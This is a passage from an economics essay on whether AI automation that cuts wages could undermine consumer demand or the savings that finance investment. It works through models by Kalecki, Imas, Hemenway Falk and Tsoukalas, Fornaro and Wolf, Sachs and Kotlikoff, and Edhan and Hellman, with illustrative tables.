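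Owners as a group therefore can't profit from their workers' spending, because it only returns money they paid out as wages. This considerably weakens Reich's argument about customers. An individual firm can still profit from the spending of other firms' employees, as a supermarket does. If workers save, total profits fall by the amount saved, and if they borrow to spend more than they earn, profits rise. In the table at the start, where workers saved 6, the owners' profit of 40 was their consumption of 16 plus investment of 30, minus that 6.

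The equation is an accounting identity, so by itself it doesn't show which side causes the other. Kalecki argued that owners' spending determines their profits, because they can decide how much to invest and consume next year but not how much they will sell or earn.

If wages are a fixed share of output, profits are the rest, so

output = (owners' consumption + investment) / (1 − wage share)

With a wage share of 60 percent and owners' spending of 40, output is 100. If machines cut the wage share to 10 percent and owners still spend 40, output falls to about 44, of which workers receive about 4 and owners 40. As in Ricardo's example, output falls steeply and the owners' income stays the same, but the cause is different. Ricardo's capitalist has less with which to employ people, whereas Kalecki's owners have plenty of machines but too few orders to keep them busy. Those owners might well stop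 investing, and then their profits would fall too.

### Spending 90 instead of 40

To keep output at 100 when wages fall from 60 to 10, the owners have to spend 90. The table shows a starting point and two of the many ways they could divide this spending. The starting point assumes that workers save nothing, so the numbers differ slightly from those in the first example.

| | Before | Owners mostly invest | Owners also pay for projects |
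|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' consumption | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Owners' consumption | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| Projects that add no productive capacity | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in productive capital | 25 | 65 | 25 |
| Output | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Profits | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| Yearly growth of capital | 3.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The growth rates are based on a capital stock worth three years' output, or 300, of which 5 percent wears out each year. Replacing the worn-out capital takes 15 a year. When firms invest 25, the remaining 10 increases the capital stock by 3.3 percent. When they invest 65, the remaining 50 increases it by 16.7 percent.

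Growing that fast requires the owners to keep spending more. After one year of investing 65, the country has enough machines to produce about 117. To sell all of it, the owners have to invest 76 and consume 29 in the second year, and still more in the third. If they only repeat the first year's 65 and 25, sales stay at 100 and a seventh of the machinery stands idle. *Tugan-Baranowsky and Effective Demand* (2007) gives the theory a Keynesian reading, in which constantly increasing investment can always make up for missing consumer demand. The example shows why the investment has to keep increasing. If the owners went back to investing 25 and still consumed 25, sales would fall to 56. Kalecki saw no reason why investment had to recover after such a fall. It might settle at a level that only replaced worn-out machines.

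Owners who wanted no growth could invest 15, just enough to replace worn-out capital, and consume 75. That is five times what they consumed before wages fell, and they might have all they want before reaching that level.

It also matters who decides how much to invest. Kalecki criticised Luxemburg for writing as if the capitalist class made this decision together, when in fact each firm decides for itself. Each of the five owner households in the example has to invest 13 to reach the total of 65. If one cuts its investment to 3, total profits fall by 10, but if the five firms share the loss equally, that household loses only 2. So each household has a reason to hold back and let the others keep sales up, much as each had a reason to cut wages first. A government that directed investment wouldn't have this problem, and neither would Sismondi's king. This suggests that an economy running on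 owners' spending would be steadier with very few owners, or with some authority over them.

### Physical room

At 16.7 percent a year, output doubles every four and a half years and grows about a hundredfold in thirty. If energy use grows in step with output, then after about 55 years people and their machines would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, based on Trammell and Korinek's figure for sunlight. More efficient machines or energy from beyond the Earth would let growth continue longer, but shortages of particular materials or sites would probably slow it much sooner.

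Growth of almost 17 percent is plausible by the standards of models of full automation, and Trammell and Korinek's model reaches 20 percent. But workers in the example still earn 10, so some tasks presumably still require human labor, and those tasks could hold growth well below the rate at which owners have to invest. The shift would also take time to begin. Firms that produce 25 of investment goods can't produce 65 next year unless most of their new equipment comes from factories that now make something else, which is the same problem as Bukharin's looms.

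Rapid investment also competes with people for what they need to live. Ricardo describes a farmer who employs a hundred men and finds that the food for fifty of them could instead feed horses that would produce more. He replaces the fifty men with horses because it is more profitable. Unless the farm's income rises enough for him to employ the men as well, they are worse off, even though the farm may produce more than before. Machines compete for food indirectly, by using land and energy that could produce it. Restrepo had to exclude this competition to show that total wages wouldn't fall.

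### What the owners might buy

In the table's projects column, the owners avoid most of these problems by spending 40 on things that use up output without adding to productive capacity. Capital grows by a manageable 3.3 percent, and everything still sells. In Kalecki's equation, this spending counts as owners' consumption, even if it looks more like heavy industry than personal luxury.

Computing and energy are the closest modern equivalent to Tugan-Baranovsky's coal and iron. Power stations run data centres, whose computers can help design better chips and power stations. If the owners sell the computing power to firms that make ordinary goods, that is investment, and more goods will need buyers later. If they use it to satisfy their own curiosity or to run simulations for pleasure, it is a project, and nobody else has to want the results. Research can be either. It uses computers and laboratory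 equipment while it is under way, but a successful discovery may let the same machines produce more, and the owners would then have to spend more for all the output to be bought.

A space programme could absorb almost any amount of metal, fuel and engineering for decades before it produced anything for sale, if it ever did. It is the only item on the list that might do this and also ease the physical limits, by giving access to minerals and sunlight beyond the Earth.

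Weapons have the longest record of using up output without adding capacity. Kalecki thought arms spending was more important to the growth of capitalist economies by the 1960s than it had been when Luxemburg wrote about outside buyers. Arms spending adds to demand if governments fund it by borrowing or by taxing owners, who in his account don't cut their own spending to match. Funding it by taxing workers doesn't add to demand, because they spend less as a result. With wages at 10, workers would have little income left to tax. Ricardo noted, in a passage quoted in Marx's *Theories of Surplus Value*, that a country's power to support fleets and armies depends on its net income. A country that produced the same surplus with fewer workers could therefore keep just as large an army.

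In Ricardo's time armies consisted of people, so a war raised the demand for labour and peace reduced it. Freni and Salvadori suggest that he saw this between 1815 and 1821, when Britain cut its army and fleet after Napoleon's defeat and the number of poor people rose. Automated weapons would keep factories busy without employing any soldiers.

When one owner buys land from another, the money changes hands but no factory receives an order, just as when households trade shares. The very rich could bid the world's most beautiful beach up to any price, as Trammell imagines, while their machines stood idle. Buying land helps replace workers' spending only if the seller spends the money on output, or if the buyer pays for something new on the land, such as a harbour or a palace.

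Spending on personal services is different because it goes to people who aren't owners. Ricardo argued that an income of £10,000 spent on fine furniture employs the people who make the furniture, while the same income spent on food and clothing for servants employs about as many people to make these, and the servants as well. He concluded that workers should want the rich to keep large households. Suppose the owners in the table's last column move 20 of the 40 they spend on projects to human attendants, who spend all their pay on goods. Everything still sells, and wage earners' consumption rises from 10 to 30, half of what it was before machines took over.

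That would be a kind of mass market, but the owners would pay for it out of their own profits and could stop whenever they liked. The attendants would depend on the owners' preference for human company, which might not last once a machine could do the job as well.

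## How demand could fail after wages fall

Owners can make up for their lost customers' spending only if they keep finding things to buy or build. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, works out what happens if they stop. Most forecasts of AI-driven growth omit this possibility because they assume an economy will produce as much as it can.

### Ten owners with enough to eat

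Imas describes an island with 100 workers and 10 owners, where everybody lives on fish and coconuts. The workers fish and harvest with the owners' nets and ladders, and they spend all their wages on food. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. When somebody invents nets that fish by themselves, the fishermen move to the coconut groves, and they may be better off because fish is now cheap. Then somebody invents an automatic coconut harvester. The workers have no other jobs to move to, so they earn nothing and can't buy food. The machines could produce 10,000 units of food, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

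Output on the island has collapsed, but the owners still eat 200 units, so the workers bear the whole loss. The parable therefore supports Reich less than it seems to. Owners who want only 200 units don't need customers, much like Ricardo's capitalist, whose income stayed the same while output halved.

The parable depends on satiation, the point at which people want no more of something however cheap it gets. Imas's example is artificial light. Lighting a home cost a day's wage in 1800, and by the 1990s the real price had fallen by a factor of 40,000, but nobody wanted 40,000 times as much light. This is good evidence of satiation in lighting but weaker evidence about consumption as a whole, because people who save money on lighting can spend it on something else.

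In his numerical model, Imas relaxes the assumption a little. Households buy a baseline amount whatever they earn, and then spend a fixed part of each extra unit of income, their marginal propensity to consume. Workers spend 90 percent of extra income and owners 20 percent. Firms produce only what households buy, so

output = baseline consumption / (1 − average propensity to consume)

where the average weights each group's propensity by its share of income. At the start the labour share is 0.60, so the average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. With baseline consumption of 38, output is 38/0.38 = 100. AI then cuts the labour share to 0.05 and prices by 30 percent. The average propensity drops to 0.235, and because people are nearly satiated, baseline consumption rises only to 40. Output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52.

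Owners get 95 percent of that 52, or about 50, up from 40. Their income rises by a quarter while output nearly halves and workers' income drops from 60 to less than 3.

Satiation explains only part of the fall in output. Even if people spent as much money on baseline consumption as before, so that a 30 percent fall in prices let them buy 43 percent more, output would reach only 71. For output to stay at 100, either baseline consumption would have to double or owners would have to spend about 58 percent of their extra income instead of 20 percent.

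Most of the remaining damage comes from the owners' savings, which disappear in this version of the model because Imas sets investment at zero. He acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. If owners save more, interest rates should normally fall until firms want to borrow the money and invest it.

He therefore adds investment, starting at 15 percent of output. After wages collapse, investment would have to exceed half of output to keep production at 100. Imas thinks this is unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. If interest rates can't fall far enough to encourage that much investment, firms respond to weak sales by investing less, which weakens sales further. Output settles at about 37 if firms keep investing 15 percent of their sales. Owners then receive about 35, down from 40, because they have cut their own investment, as Kalecki's equation implies.

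Imas still thinks that a contraction is unlikely, though weak demand might slow AI-driven growth. He expects automation to be gradual, with people keeping work that requires physical presence, trust or a legally required human judgement. He doubts that anyone stays satiated for long, since earlier generations never imagined air conditioning or video games, and AI might offer life extension or personalised companions. Owners' savings could pay for developing such products. He also expects governments to respond with more social insurance, shorter working weeks or public investment funds before growth turns negative.

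With baseline consumption at 40, output in his model falls below 100 as soon as the labour share drops below 57 percent, even if automation is gradual. A slow transition would help mainly by allowing time for new products, investment and policy to develop. The argument that new wants would sustain demand is stronger, but air conditioning and video games became large industries by selling to millions of people, and it's not obvious that a few owners' new wants would lead to as much spending.

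### Why firms sack their own customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms might keep replacing staff even when they can see their customers disappearing. It generalises the problem of the five firms in the first example, where a firm that replaced its staff lost only a fifth of the spending that its layoffs eliminated.

Take N identical firms that pay a wage w for each job. AI can do the same job at a cost of c, which saves s = w − c. A displaced worker gets back a fraction η of the lost wage from a new job or from benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on what these firms sell. Each automated job therefore reduces the sector's total sales by

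ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

All N firms sell the same quantity at the same price, so each receives 1/N of total sales. A firm that automates a job keeps the full saving, s. Total sales fall by ℓ, but the firm loses only ℓ/N, and its rivals lose the rest.

Firms automate the easiest jobs first. If a firm has already automated a share α of its jobs, installing AI in the next one costs k × α. The firm stops when that cost equals what it still gains:

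- a firm acting alone stops at α = (s − ℓ/N)/k
- firms maximising their joint profit stop at α = (s − ℓ)/k

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their pay. With the wage set at 1, s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35. If k is also 1, the results are as follows.

| Number of firms | Jobs automated | Extra profit per original job, as a share of the wage | Workers' income compared with before |
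|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1% | 76% |
| 2 | 53% | 4.6% | 63% |
| 5 | 63% | 2.2% | 56% |
| Very many | 70% | 0% | 51% |

With very many firms, each automates twice as many jobs as would maximise their joint profit, and the whole gain from automation disappears. Firms do this even if they foresee the result, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. A firm gains by automating more than rivals that hold back, and if they don't hold back, it loses sales anyway and is better off with the savings from automating.

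A monopolist avoids automating too much because it bears all of the lost sales itself. A small class that coordinated its firms would also automate less than many competing owners would, and it would be richer for it. Its workers would be better off than under competition, but they would still lose a quarter of their income, because the class would limit automation only to protect its sales.

This difference disappears as AI gets cheaper and easier to install. The factor of two requires installation costs to be fairly high (k greater than s), a condition stated in the paper's June 2026 version. If AI cost nothing to run, a monopolist in the example would replace every worker once k fell to 0.65, just as competing firms would. The trap is therefore mostly a problem of partial automation, because when machines can do every job cheaply, replacing everyone also maximises the owners' joint profit.

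In the model's harshest case, every firm automates completely and ends up poorer than if none had. If installation is free and there are many firms, this happens when the saving is smaller than the lost sales, so in the example AI would have to cost more than 65 percent of the wage. Cheaper AI can have the same result if installation is costly. If there are very many firms, AI costs 40 percent of the wage and k is 0.6, every firm would still automate completely and lose 5 percent of a wage per job.

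Falling wages would make workers cheaper to keep, but this wouldn't remove the error unless wages fell almost to the cost of AI. At that point, even people with jobs would have little to spend.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't expect firms to solve the problem by agreement. If half the firms in a very large sector formed a coalition, they would cut their automation from 70 to about 53 percent of jobs, while the others would stay at 70. Each member would gain by cheating, and firms can't easily observe how much their rivals have automated. But in the model, each firm has its own owner. If the same few households held shares in all the firms, they would lose at one firm what they gained at another, so they would have a reason to restrain all the managers. The trap may therefore be weakest where ownership is most concentrated.

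### Where the missing money goes

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model, an AI does exactly as much work as the person it replaces, and firms sell all their output at whatever price buyers will pay. A loss of demand therefore lowers prices, whereas on Imas's island it leaves machines idle. All the output is still consumed, though different people may consume it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider AI that produces more than a worker does. They find that it makes the trap worse, because each firm automates to take customers from its rivals and these gains cancel out. But they concede that measuring losses in money understates what buyers gain from lower prices. The same objection applies to the basic model, at least for anyone who still buys these goods.

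The model assumes that owners buy no mass-market goods. The paper's defence is that the rich already have all the mass-market goods they want, so they spend extra income on luxuries, which factories can't quickly switch to making. This seems reasonable for one sector over a few years. It doesn't show that owners as a class lose, because makers of luxuries gain what makers of ordinary goods lose. The model also leaves out any spending by those who receive the money that firms pay for AI and its installation.

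Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that some of the money would go unspent. Owners save more than workers do, and in a frictionless economy interest rates would fall until someone borrowed those savings and spent them. This adjustment stalls if interest rates are already near zero, or if the workers' loss is permanent, because workers can't borrow to cover a permanent loss. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's argument about the whole economy, like Imas's, depends on savings not becoming investment.

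They also test what happens if owners do spend a fraction h of their profits in the sector. Each automated job then reduces demand by

ℓ − h × s

With the paper's illustrative numbers, this is zero when h is 0.5, so owners who spent half their profits on the sector's goods would fully replace the lost spending. If installation were also free, the trap would disappear. But when the saving from AI is smaller than the lost sales, which is when automation harms owners most, they would have to spend more than their entire profit to replace the lost spending.

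Installation costs make owners' spending less effective at reducing automation. With seven firms in the example, when owners spend half of all profits in the sector, automation falls only from 65 to 61 percent of jobs, while the joint optimum remains at 35 percent. Each firm ignores how its installation costs reduce the profits that owners have to spend. But this result again depends on the assumption that money spent on installation leaves the sector for good.

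*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about local markets. Owners' spending changes the size of the problem but does not remove it, as long as workers spend at least as large a share of their income locally as owners do. The problem can disappear if workers who lose their jobs quickly find new ones nearby, but jobs in another region don't help the firms they used to buy from.

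Published criticism has focused on remedies for the trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that only a tax on each automated job would fully correct firms' incentives. The right tax is ℓ × (1 − 1/N), the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals, or about 35 percent of a wage in the example with many firms. A tax on profits takes the same fraction whatever a firm does, so the firm's best choice stays the same. A basic income adds the same amount to demand however much firms automate, so it doesn't change their choice either.

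Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* objects that a basic income also changes what people do after losing a job. Someone with a guaranteed income can afford to retrain or wait for a better offer, which raises η and shrinks the problem. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas limit their claim to a payment with no such effects, and they agree that anything that raises η helps. So the disagreement is about how people would use the money.

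The tax could also do harm if AI complements workers instead of replacing them. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, find that a fixed tax designed for AI that replaces workers would then cause large losses. They would tax automation when real wages fall and subsidise it when real wages rise. This is consistent with the layoff trap. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy.

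Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes, and AI* reads the model as a new version of Marx's argument that competition forces firms to undermine the system they depend on, combined with Keynes's warning about cutting wages everywhere at once. It argues that the tax is too weak and calls for social coordination of investment. A monopolist and a socialist planner would both fix the error by making one decision for all the firms, but the gains would go to different people.

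### Turning a slump into a boom

In a real economy, a central bank would probably react to falling demand. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, build a model in which its reaction decides whether AI causes a slump or a boom. Workers spend all their wages. The owners, roughly the richest 1 percent, also enjoy holding wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger part of their income as they get richer. Capital does a share J of all tasks, and J is also capital's share of income. Leaving out the cost of adjusting investment, the model implies

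J × output = owners' consumption + investment

In Kalecki's equation, if J, the owners' share of income, rises from 40 to 50 percent and owners continue to spend 40, output falls from 100 to 80 and workers' income falls from 60 to 40. In the full model, weak sales also discourage investment, which deepens the slump.

A central bank can prevent this by cutting interest rates until owners and firms spend more. Suppose AI allows the economy to produce 125. Owners' consumption and investment together would have to rise to 62.5, and workers would receive the other 62.5, slightly more than before. Fornaro and Wolf find that investment leads the boom at first, and that workers' consumption eventually rises because the growth in output outweighs the fall in their share.

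At first, firms need fewer workers, so real wages have to fall to keep everyone employed. Employers find it hard to cut nominal wages, so prices have to rise instead. The central bank may therefore have to accept inflation while unemployment is a threat, even though productivity is rising quickly.

Later, workers' smaller share of income keeps consumption weak. The interest rate needed for full employment may then fall below zero, and the central bank can't cut its rate that far. Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies or cuts in taxes on labour, which make workers cheaper to hire and give them more to spend. They don't claim that a slump is the likely outcome.

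All this applies while people still have jobs. In the model, firms always need labour for the tasks that machines can't do. If machines could do everything, a lower interest rate might encourage owners to build more machines, but there would be no jobs to subsidise.

When capacity is idle, a government with its own currency can also create money and pay it to people who will spend it. Firms can then meet the new orders by running their idle machines. In Imas's example, restoring output to 100 would take payments to workers of about 41 in new money, or about 52 if the government taxed owners to fund them. The tax-funded payments would have to be larger because the tax makes owners spend a little less.

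| | Before AI | Slump | Payments from a tax on owners | Payments from new money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Workers' income, including payments | 60 | 3 | 57 | 46 |
| Owners' income after tax | 40 | 50 | 43 | 95 |

The owners do better in the slump than with the tax, even though the tax would bring back all their customers. This counts against Reich's hope that AI leaders will come to favour redistribution out of self-interest. The owners do far better with newly created money than with the tax, because the new money comes back to them as profit.

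It could also cause inflation later. Households save about 41 a year in this case, and most of those savings belong to the owners. If they ever tried to spend what they had accumulated, prices would rise because the machines would already be running at full capacity. Shortages of energy or materials could cause inflation sooner. A government could therefore fix a lack of demand for some time without the owners' agreement, and probably without much resistance from them if it funded the payments with new money.

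Imas prefers a sovereign wealth fund, which would invest on the public's behalf and give people a share of the growing income from capital. Alaska and the United Arab Emirates already have such funds. He thinks this would support demand without discouraging innovation, which a tax on AI companies might do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would answer that this income doesn't stop firms from automating too much. Both views can be right, since Imas wants to replace lost spending and the other two want to prevent wasteful layoffs. When AI becomes so cheap that automating everything maximises firms' joint profit, only the lost spending remains a problem.

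### The scare of February 2026

In February 2026, a "thought exercise" by James van Geelen, the founder of the analysis firm Citrini Research, brought the fear of a consumer collapse to a wide audience (Fortune, 2026). It described a "global intelligence crisis" in which AI displaces human intelligence as the economy's scarce input. The scenario included "ghost GDP", which is output that appears in the national accounts but doesn't circulate as household spending.

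The phrase is misleading, because GDP counts only output that someone buys or that firms add to their inventories. Output that workers don't buy must go to investment, exports, government purchases or the consumption of people who still have an income. That output is real, though such an economy could be terrible for most people.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the scenario as one that treats the collapse as inevitable. They point out that firms able to foresee the collapse should act as a brake on it, then use their model to explain why competition might stop firms from doing so. Fornaro and Wolf's central bank could also act as a brake, as could a government that pays people directly.

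*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) uses a stress test to explore a similar fear. In its model, falling demand squeezes profit margins, which pushes firms to automate more. In the rapid scenario, the labour share falls by 20 to 40 percent. Much of the result follows from the assumption that workers spend 85 percent of extra income and owners only 15 percent. The test shows how bad things might get but gives little indication of how likely that is.

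Under conditions closer to the present, the estimated fall in demand is tiny. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) calculates what happens to demand when AI earns its owners one more dollar. Exposed workers lose 2.5 cents of labour income, while higher spending by shareholders and higher pay for other workers add about 2.1 cents, leaving a gap of 0.36 cents. If AI earned its owners 10 percent of GDP, the gap would be less than 0.04 percent of GDP. The calculation covers small changes from current conditions, so it can't rule out a collapse after a very large one.

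Recent American data are ambiguous. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 but cited AI for only about 55,000 of them. Business investment overtook consumer spending as the largest contributor to growth in the first quarter of 2026, and the personal saving rate fell to 3.6 percent in March. They consider these figures consistent with strain on consumers. But growth led by investment could also mean that owners' spending is starting to replace workers' spending, and a lower saving rate means households are spending more of what they earn.

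A better sign of the layoff trap would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support. Layoffs have not yet reached the scale needed to see this, according to the paper that proposes the idea.

How much lost wages would hurt sales also depends on who does the buying. The stress test puts high-income households' share of American consumption at 47 to 65 percent, citing Moody's and household surveys, which leaves 35 to 53 percent for everyone else. Firms may therefore already depend less on the majority's spending than in the example of the hundred households, where workers bought more than three quarters of consumer goods.

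But many of the people who spend the most are lawyers, managers and programmers who live on salaries rather than income from capital. AI may threaten their work before it threatens an electrician's. An economy that relies on their spending could lose a lot of demand even if most workers kept their jobs.

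## When automation can be financed without workers' savings

In Imas's model, output falls after wages collapse because owners save more than firms want to invest. Other economists have worried about the opposite problem, too little saving. Some of the money for new machines comes from what workers save out of their wages, so automation that cuts wages could run out of funding. If so, owners need reasonably paid workers as a source of finance even when they don't need them as customers.

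### When only the young save

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) gives a simple version of this argument. In its model, everybody lives for two periods. The young are unskilled and own nothing, so their only income is wages, half of which they invest in machines and their own training. The old collect the income from those machines and skills and spend all of it before they die. Machines and skills last for one period, so the previous generation's wages pay for every machine.

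Output is

10 × (L + u × M)^0.6 × S^0.4

where L is the number of young workers (set at 1), M is machines, S is skills and u is how much unskilled work one machine does. (The paper's text gives both exponents as 0.5, but its results fit 0.6 and 0.4.) Machines compete directly with the young and help the skilled. One day u jumps from 1 to 10 without warning.

| | Before | When machines improve | Long run |
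|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the young | 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Output | 18.1 | 51.9 | 22.7 |
| Income of the old | 13.0 | 49.4 | 20.6 |
| Saving | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

In this example, automation loses most of its funding and the stock of machines halves, as feared. But output still ends up a quarter higher than before, because each machine does ten times as much work. Even so, every generation after the one that was old when machines improved is worse off than people were before the improvement.

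The result also depends on how easily machines replace the young. Sachs and Kotlikoff point out that in a Cobb-Douglas economy, where the elasticity of substitution is one throughout, better machines would raise the wages of the young.

The result depends even more on the model's assumption that the old spend all their income. When machines improve, the old receive 49 and the young save 1.3 less than before. If the old had saved that 1.3, less than 3 percent of their income, investment wouldn't have fallen that period.

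A government can do the saving instead. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, the government takes about a fifth of the machines from the old, reinvests enough of the return to keep that stake intact, and pays the rest to the young. Every generation is then better off than before the invention, including the one that loses some of its machines. The young still earn a wage of only 2.0, but they receive another 5.2 from the government and save half of their total income. The economy ends up with nearly twice as many machines as it had at the start.

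*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) describes a case in which output does fall. Firms make goods from physical capital and computer code, and people either write code or provide services that machines can't. Initially, no code survives from one period of 30 to 40 years to the next. An invention then lets 70 percent of it survive. At first coding pays better and wages rise by 7.6 percent. National income peaks at 7.8 percent above its old level. But old code piles up, and each new generation of coders has to compete with it. In the long run, wages are 25 percent lower than before the invention, the capital stock is 65 percent smaller and national income is 4.2 percent lower.

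Falling wages explain only part of the loss of capital. People can also put their savings into durable code, which leaves less to pay for buildings and equipment.

These figures assume that the young save a fifth of their resources. When Benzell and colleagues raise this to 85 percent and change nothing else, national income ends up 16.8 percent higher than at the start, although there is still a third less capital. The saving rate therefore determines whether the same invention makes the economy richer or poorer. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, likewise find that better robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when the saving rate is low. In some versions of their model, small improvements do harm while large ones do good.

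### People who can't spend it all

Benzell and colleagues say their result would not arise if households behaved like a single family that lives forever. A shortage of capital raises interest rates, and such a family would respond by saving more. They assume instead that each generation is selfish, and they consider the evidence that parents don't save for their children very strong.

Kotlikoff makes the same case for general readers in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, arguing that the old spend their capital and the young can't afford to replace it. He reports that one journal after another has rejected *Robots Are Us* as too conjectural, and says he hopes the journals are right.

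He also considers people who own too much to spend before they die. He thinks they would move their capital offshore and leave it for their heirs to spend over time, especially if a few people owned most of the code. But a small class that owned most productive capital would consist almost entirely of such people. Someone who dies with most of a fortune unspent has saved it, whether or not they cared about their heirs. Capital that moves abroad may be lost to one country, but it can still pay for machines.

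The saving collapse is therefore a serious possibility in an economy where ordinary people own the capital and spend it down in retirement. It is much weaker evidence that a few very rich owners would run out of money for machines.

### How artificial labour pays for more of itself

Edhan and Hellman, in their draft of 6 October 2026, start from the fact that when artificial labour takes over a job, the worker loses the wage but the machine's owner collects what the machine earns. Automation therefore reduces workers' savings and increases owners' savings. The question is when owners' savings alone become large enough to finance automation.

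They divide income into three streams. Physical capital earns a share α of output. Artificial labour earns a share q of what is left, and people earn the rest:

- physical capital: α
- artificial labour: (1 − α) × q
- people: (1 − α) × (1 − q)

Each stream has its own saving rate, which stays fixed. Leaving out what people save from wages gives non-labour saving:

non-labour saving = output × [s_K × α + s_A × (1 − α) × q]

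Here s_K and s_A are the saving rates for income from capital and from artificial labour.

They compare this with an investment requirement, the least that owners must spend to keep automation going. Part of this spending replaces worn-out capital and artificial labour, part maintains the technology that makes the remaining workers more productive, and the rest extends automation to new tasks at a target pace.

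The breakaway surplus, B, is the difference:

B = non-labour saving − investment requirement

Automation breakaway happens when B reaches zero and further automation no longer needs any saving from wages.

Breakaway and full automation are separate events, and either can come first. An economy might stop needing workers' savings while it still needs people for many tasks. Or machines might do almost everything while the next round of automation costs so much that it still requires savings from wages.

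### An illustration

These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and don't come from Edhan and Hellman. Output is 100, physical capital earns 35, owners save 40 percent of all non-labour income, and automation needs investment of 22.

| Artificial labour's share of the other 65 | People's income | Non-labour saving | Breakaway surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65 | 14 | −8 |
| 15% | 55 | 18 | −4 |
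| 31% | 45 | 22 | 0 |
| 50% | 33 | 27 | 5 |
| 100% | 0 | 40 | 18 |

With no artificial labour, saving from non-labour income falls short by 8 percent of total income, and workers have to save about 12 percent of their wages to fill the gap. Breakaway, the point at which their savings are no longer needed, comes when artificial labour earns about 20 percent of total income, or about 31 percent of the 65 percent that goes to labour. Human workers still earn about 45 percent of total income at that point, so the economy would look fairly ordinary to most people.

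If capital and artificial labour have the same saving rate, the point of breakaway depends on only two numbers:

people's share of income at breakaway = 1 − (investment requirement as a share of output / saving rate)

The answer changes a lot if either number changes. If owners save 50 percent instead of 40, breakaway comes when people still earn 56 percent of income. If they save 30 percent, it comes only when people's share has fallen to 27 percent. Owners who saved less than 22 percent would never reach it, even after wages had disappeared. Nobody knows how much investment full automation would need, so the 45 percent figure is not a forecast.

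The country of a hundred households was close to breakaway by this measure. Its owners saved 24 of their 40 in income, or 60 percent, and firms invested 30. If wages had fallen from 60 to 50, the owners' saving would have covered all of that investment.

Past breakaway, the danger is too much saving rather than too little. In the row where artificial labour earns half of the 65, non-labour saving exceeds the requirement by 5, and workers' savings add to that excess. Owners have to find something else to buy or build with the excess, or sales fall as they do in Imas's model. Edhan and Hellman leave this problem out because in their model the economy always sells everything it can produce.

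### Whether breakaway lasts

An economy that reaches breakaway could later lose it. Edhan and Hellman prove that it stays past breakaway only if, whenever the surplus is zero, the next change in the economy doesn't make it negative. In the simplest case, owners keep their stocks of capital and artificial labour constant and only extend automation to more tasks. Each extension then has to add at least as much to non-labour saving as it adds to the cost of continuing.

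That cost can rise steeply. If β is the share of tasks machines already do, the investment needed to extend automation is

target pace / (χ × (1 − β))

where χ measures how much progress a unit of investment buys. At a constant pace, the next step costs five times as much when machines do 90 percent of tasks as when they do half, and fifty times as much at 99 percent. Owners who broke away at the halfway point could later find themselves short of money, at a time when there were few wages left to save from.

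Edhan and Hellman allow the target pace to slow as fewer tasks remain. If it slows in proportion to the number of tasks left, the cost stays flat and the problem disappears. One reason they suggest for the slowdown is that fewer investment opportunities remain outside automation by then, so automation needn't advance as fast to compete with them. This is an assumption about the last stretch of automation, which no one has observed.

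In the model, adding artificial labour always raises non-labour saving, but it also raises the amount owners must replace each year. If the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour in the illustration is about 1.7, a 1 percent larger stock of artificial labour adds about 0.07 to non-labour saving. That covers the extra replacement only if replacing worn-out artificial labour takes less than about 6.7 a year, a third of the 20 that artificial labour earns. If chips and robots wore out or became obsolete faster than that, buying more of them would move the economy away from breakaway.

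### Breaking away while output falls

Automation can strengthen breakaway even when it reduces total output. Non-labour saving depends on both output and the owners' share of it, so a large enough rise in that share can outweigh the loss of output.

In the same illustration, suppose machines do 35 percent of tasks when the economy reaches breakaway, and owners raise this to 38.5 percent. Output falls because there isn't yet enough artificial labour to do the extra tasks as well as people did them.

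| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 99 |
| People's income | 45 | 42.4 |
| Non-labour income | 55 | 56.6 |
| Non-labour saving | 22 | 22.6 |

These figures also fit Edhan and Hellman's production function with an elasticity of about 1.7. People lose 2.6 and owners gain 1.6. Non-labour saving rises by 0.6, so the surplus grows as long as the extension adds less than 0.6 to the investment requirement. Ricardo's machine similarly reduced the country's output without harming the capitalist.

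It is less clear why anyone would automate tasks that people still do better, since a firm that can hire people at the going wage would normally keep them for such tasks. The model can't explain this because it assumes a minimum pace of automation rather than deriving it from firms' decisions. Owners acting together would have a motive, because automating these tasks raises their combined income.

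### Giving up workers' money early

Owners who could do without worker saving might still want to use it, so Edhan and Hellman also ask how long an investor would choose to rely on it. The investor decides what fraction of worker saving to draw on and can only reduce that fraction over time. Worker saving brings in money each year, but using outside money costs more than using the investor's own profits, because banks charge fees, contracts take work, and lenders want information and perhaps a say in decisions. Reducing the fraction quickly also costs more than reducing it slowly.

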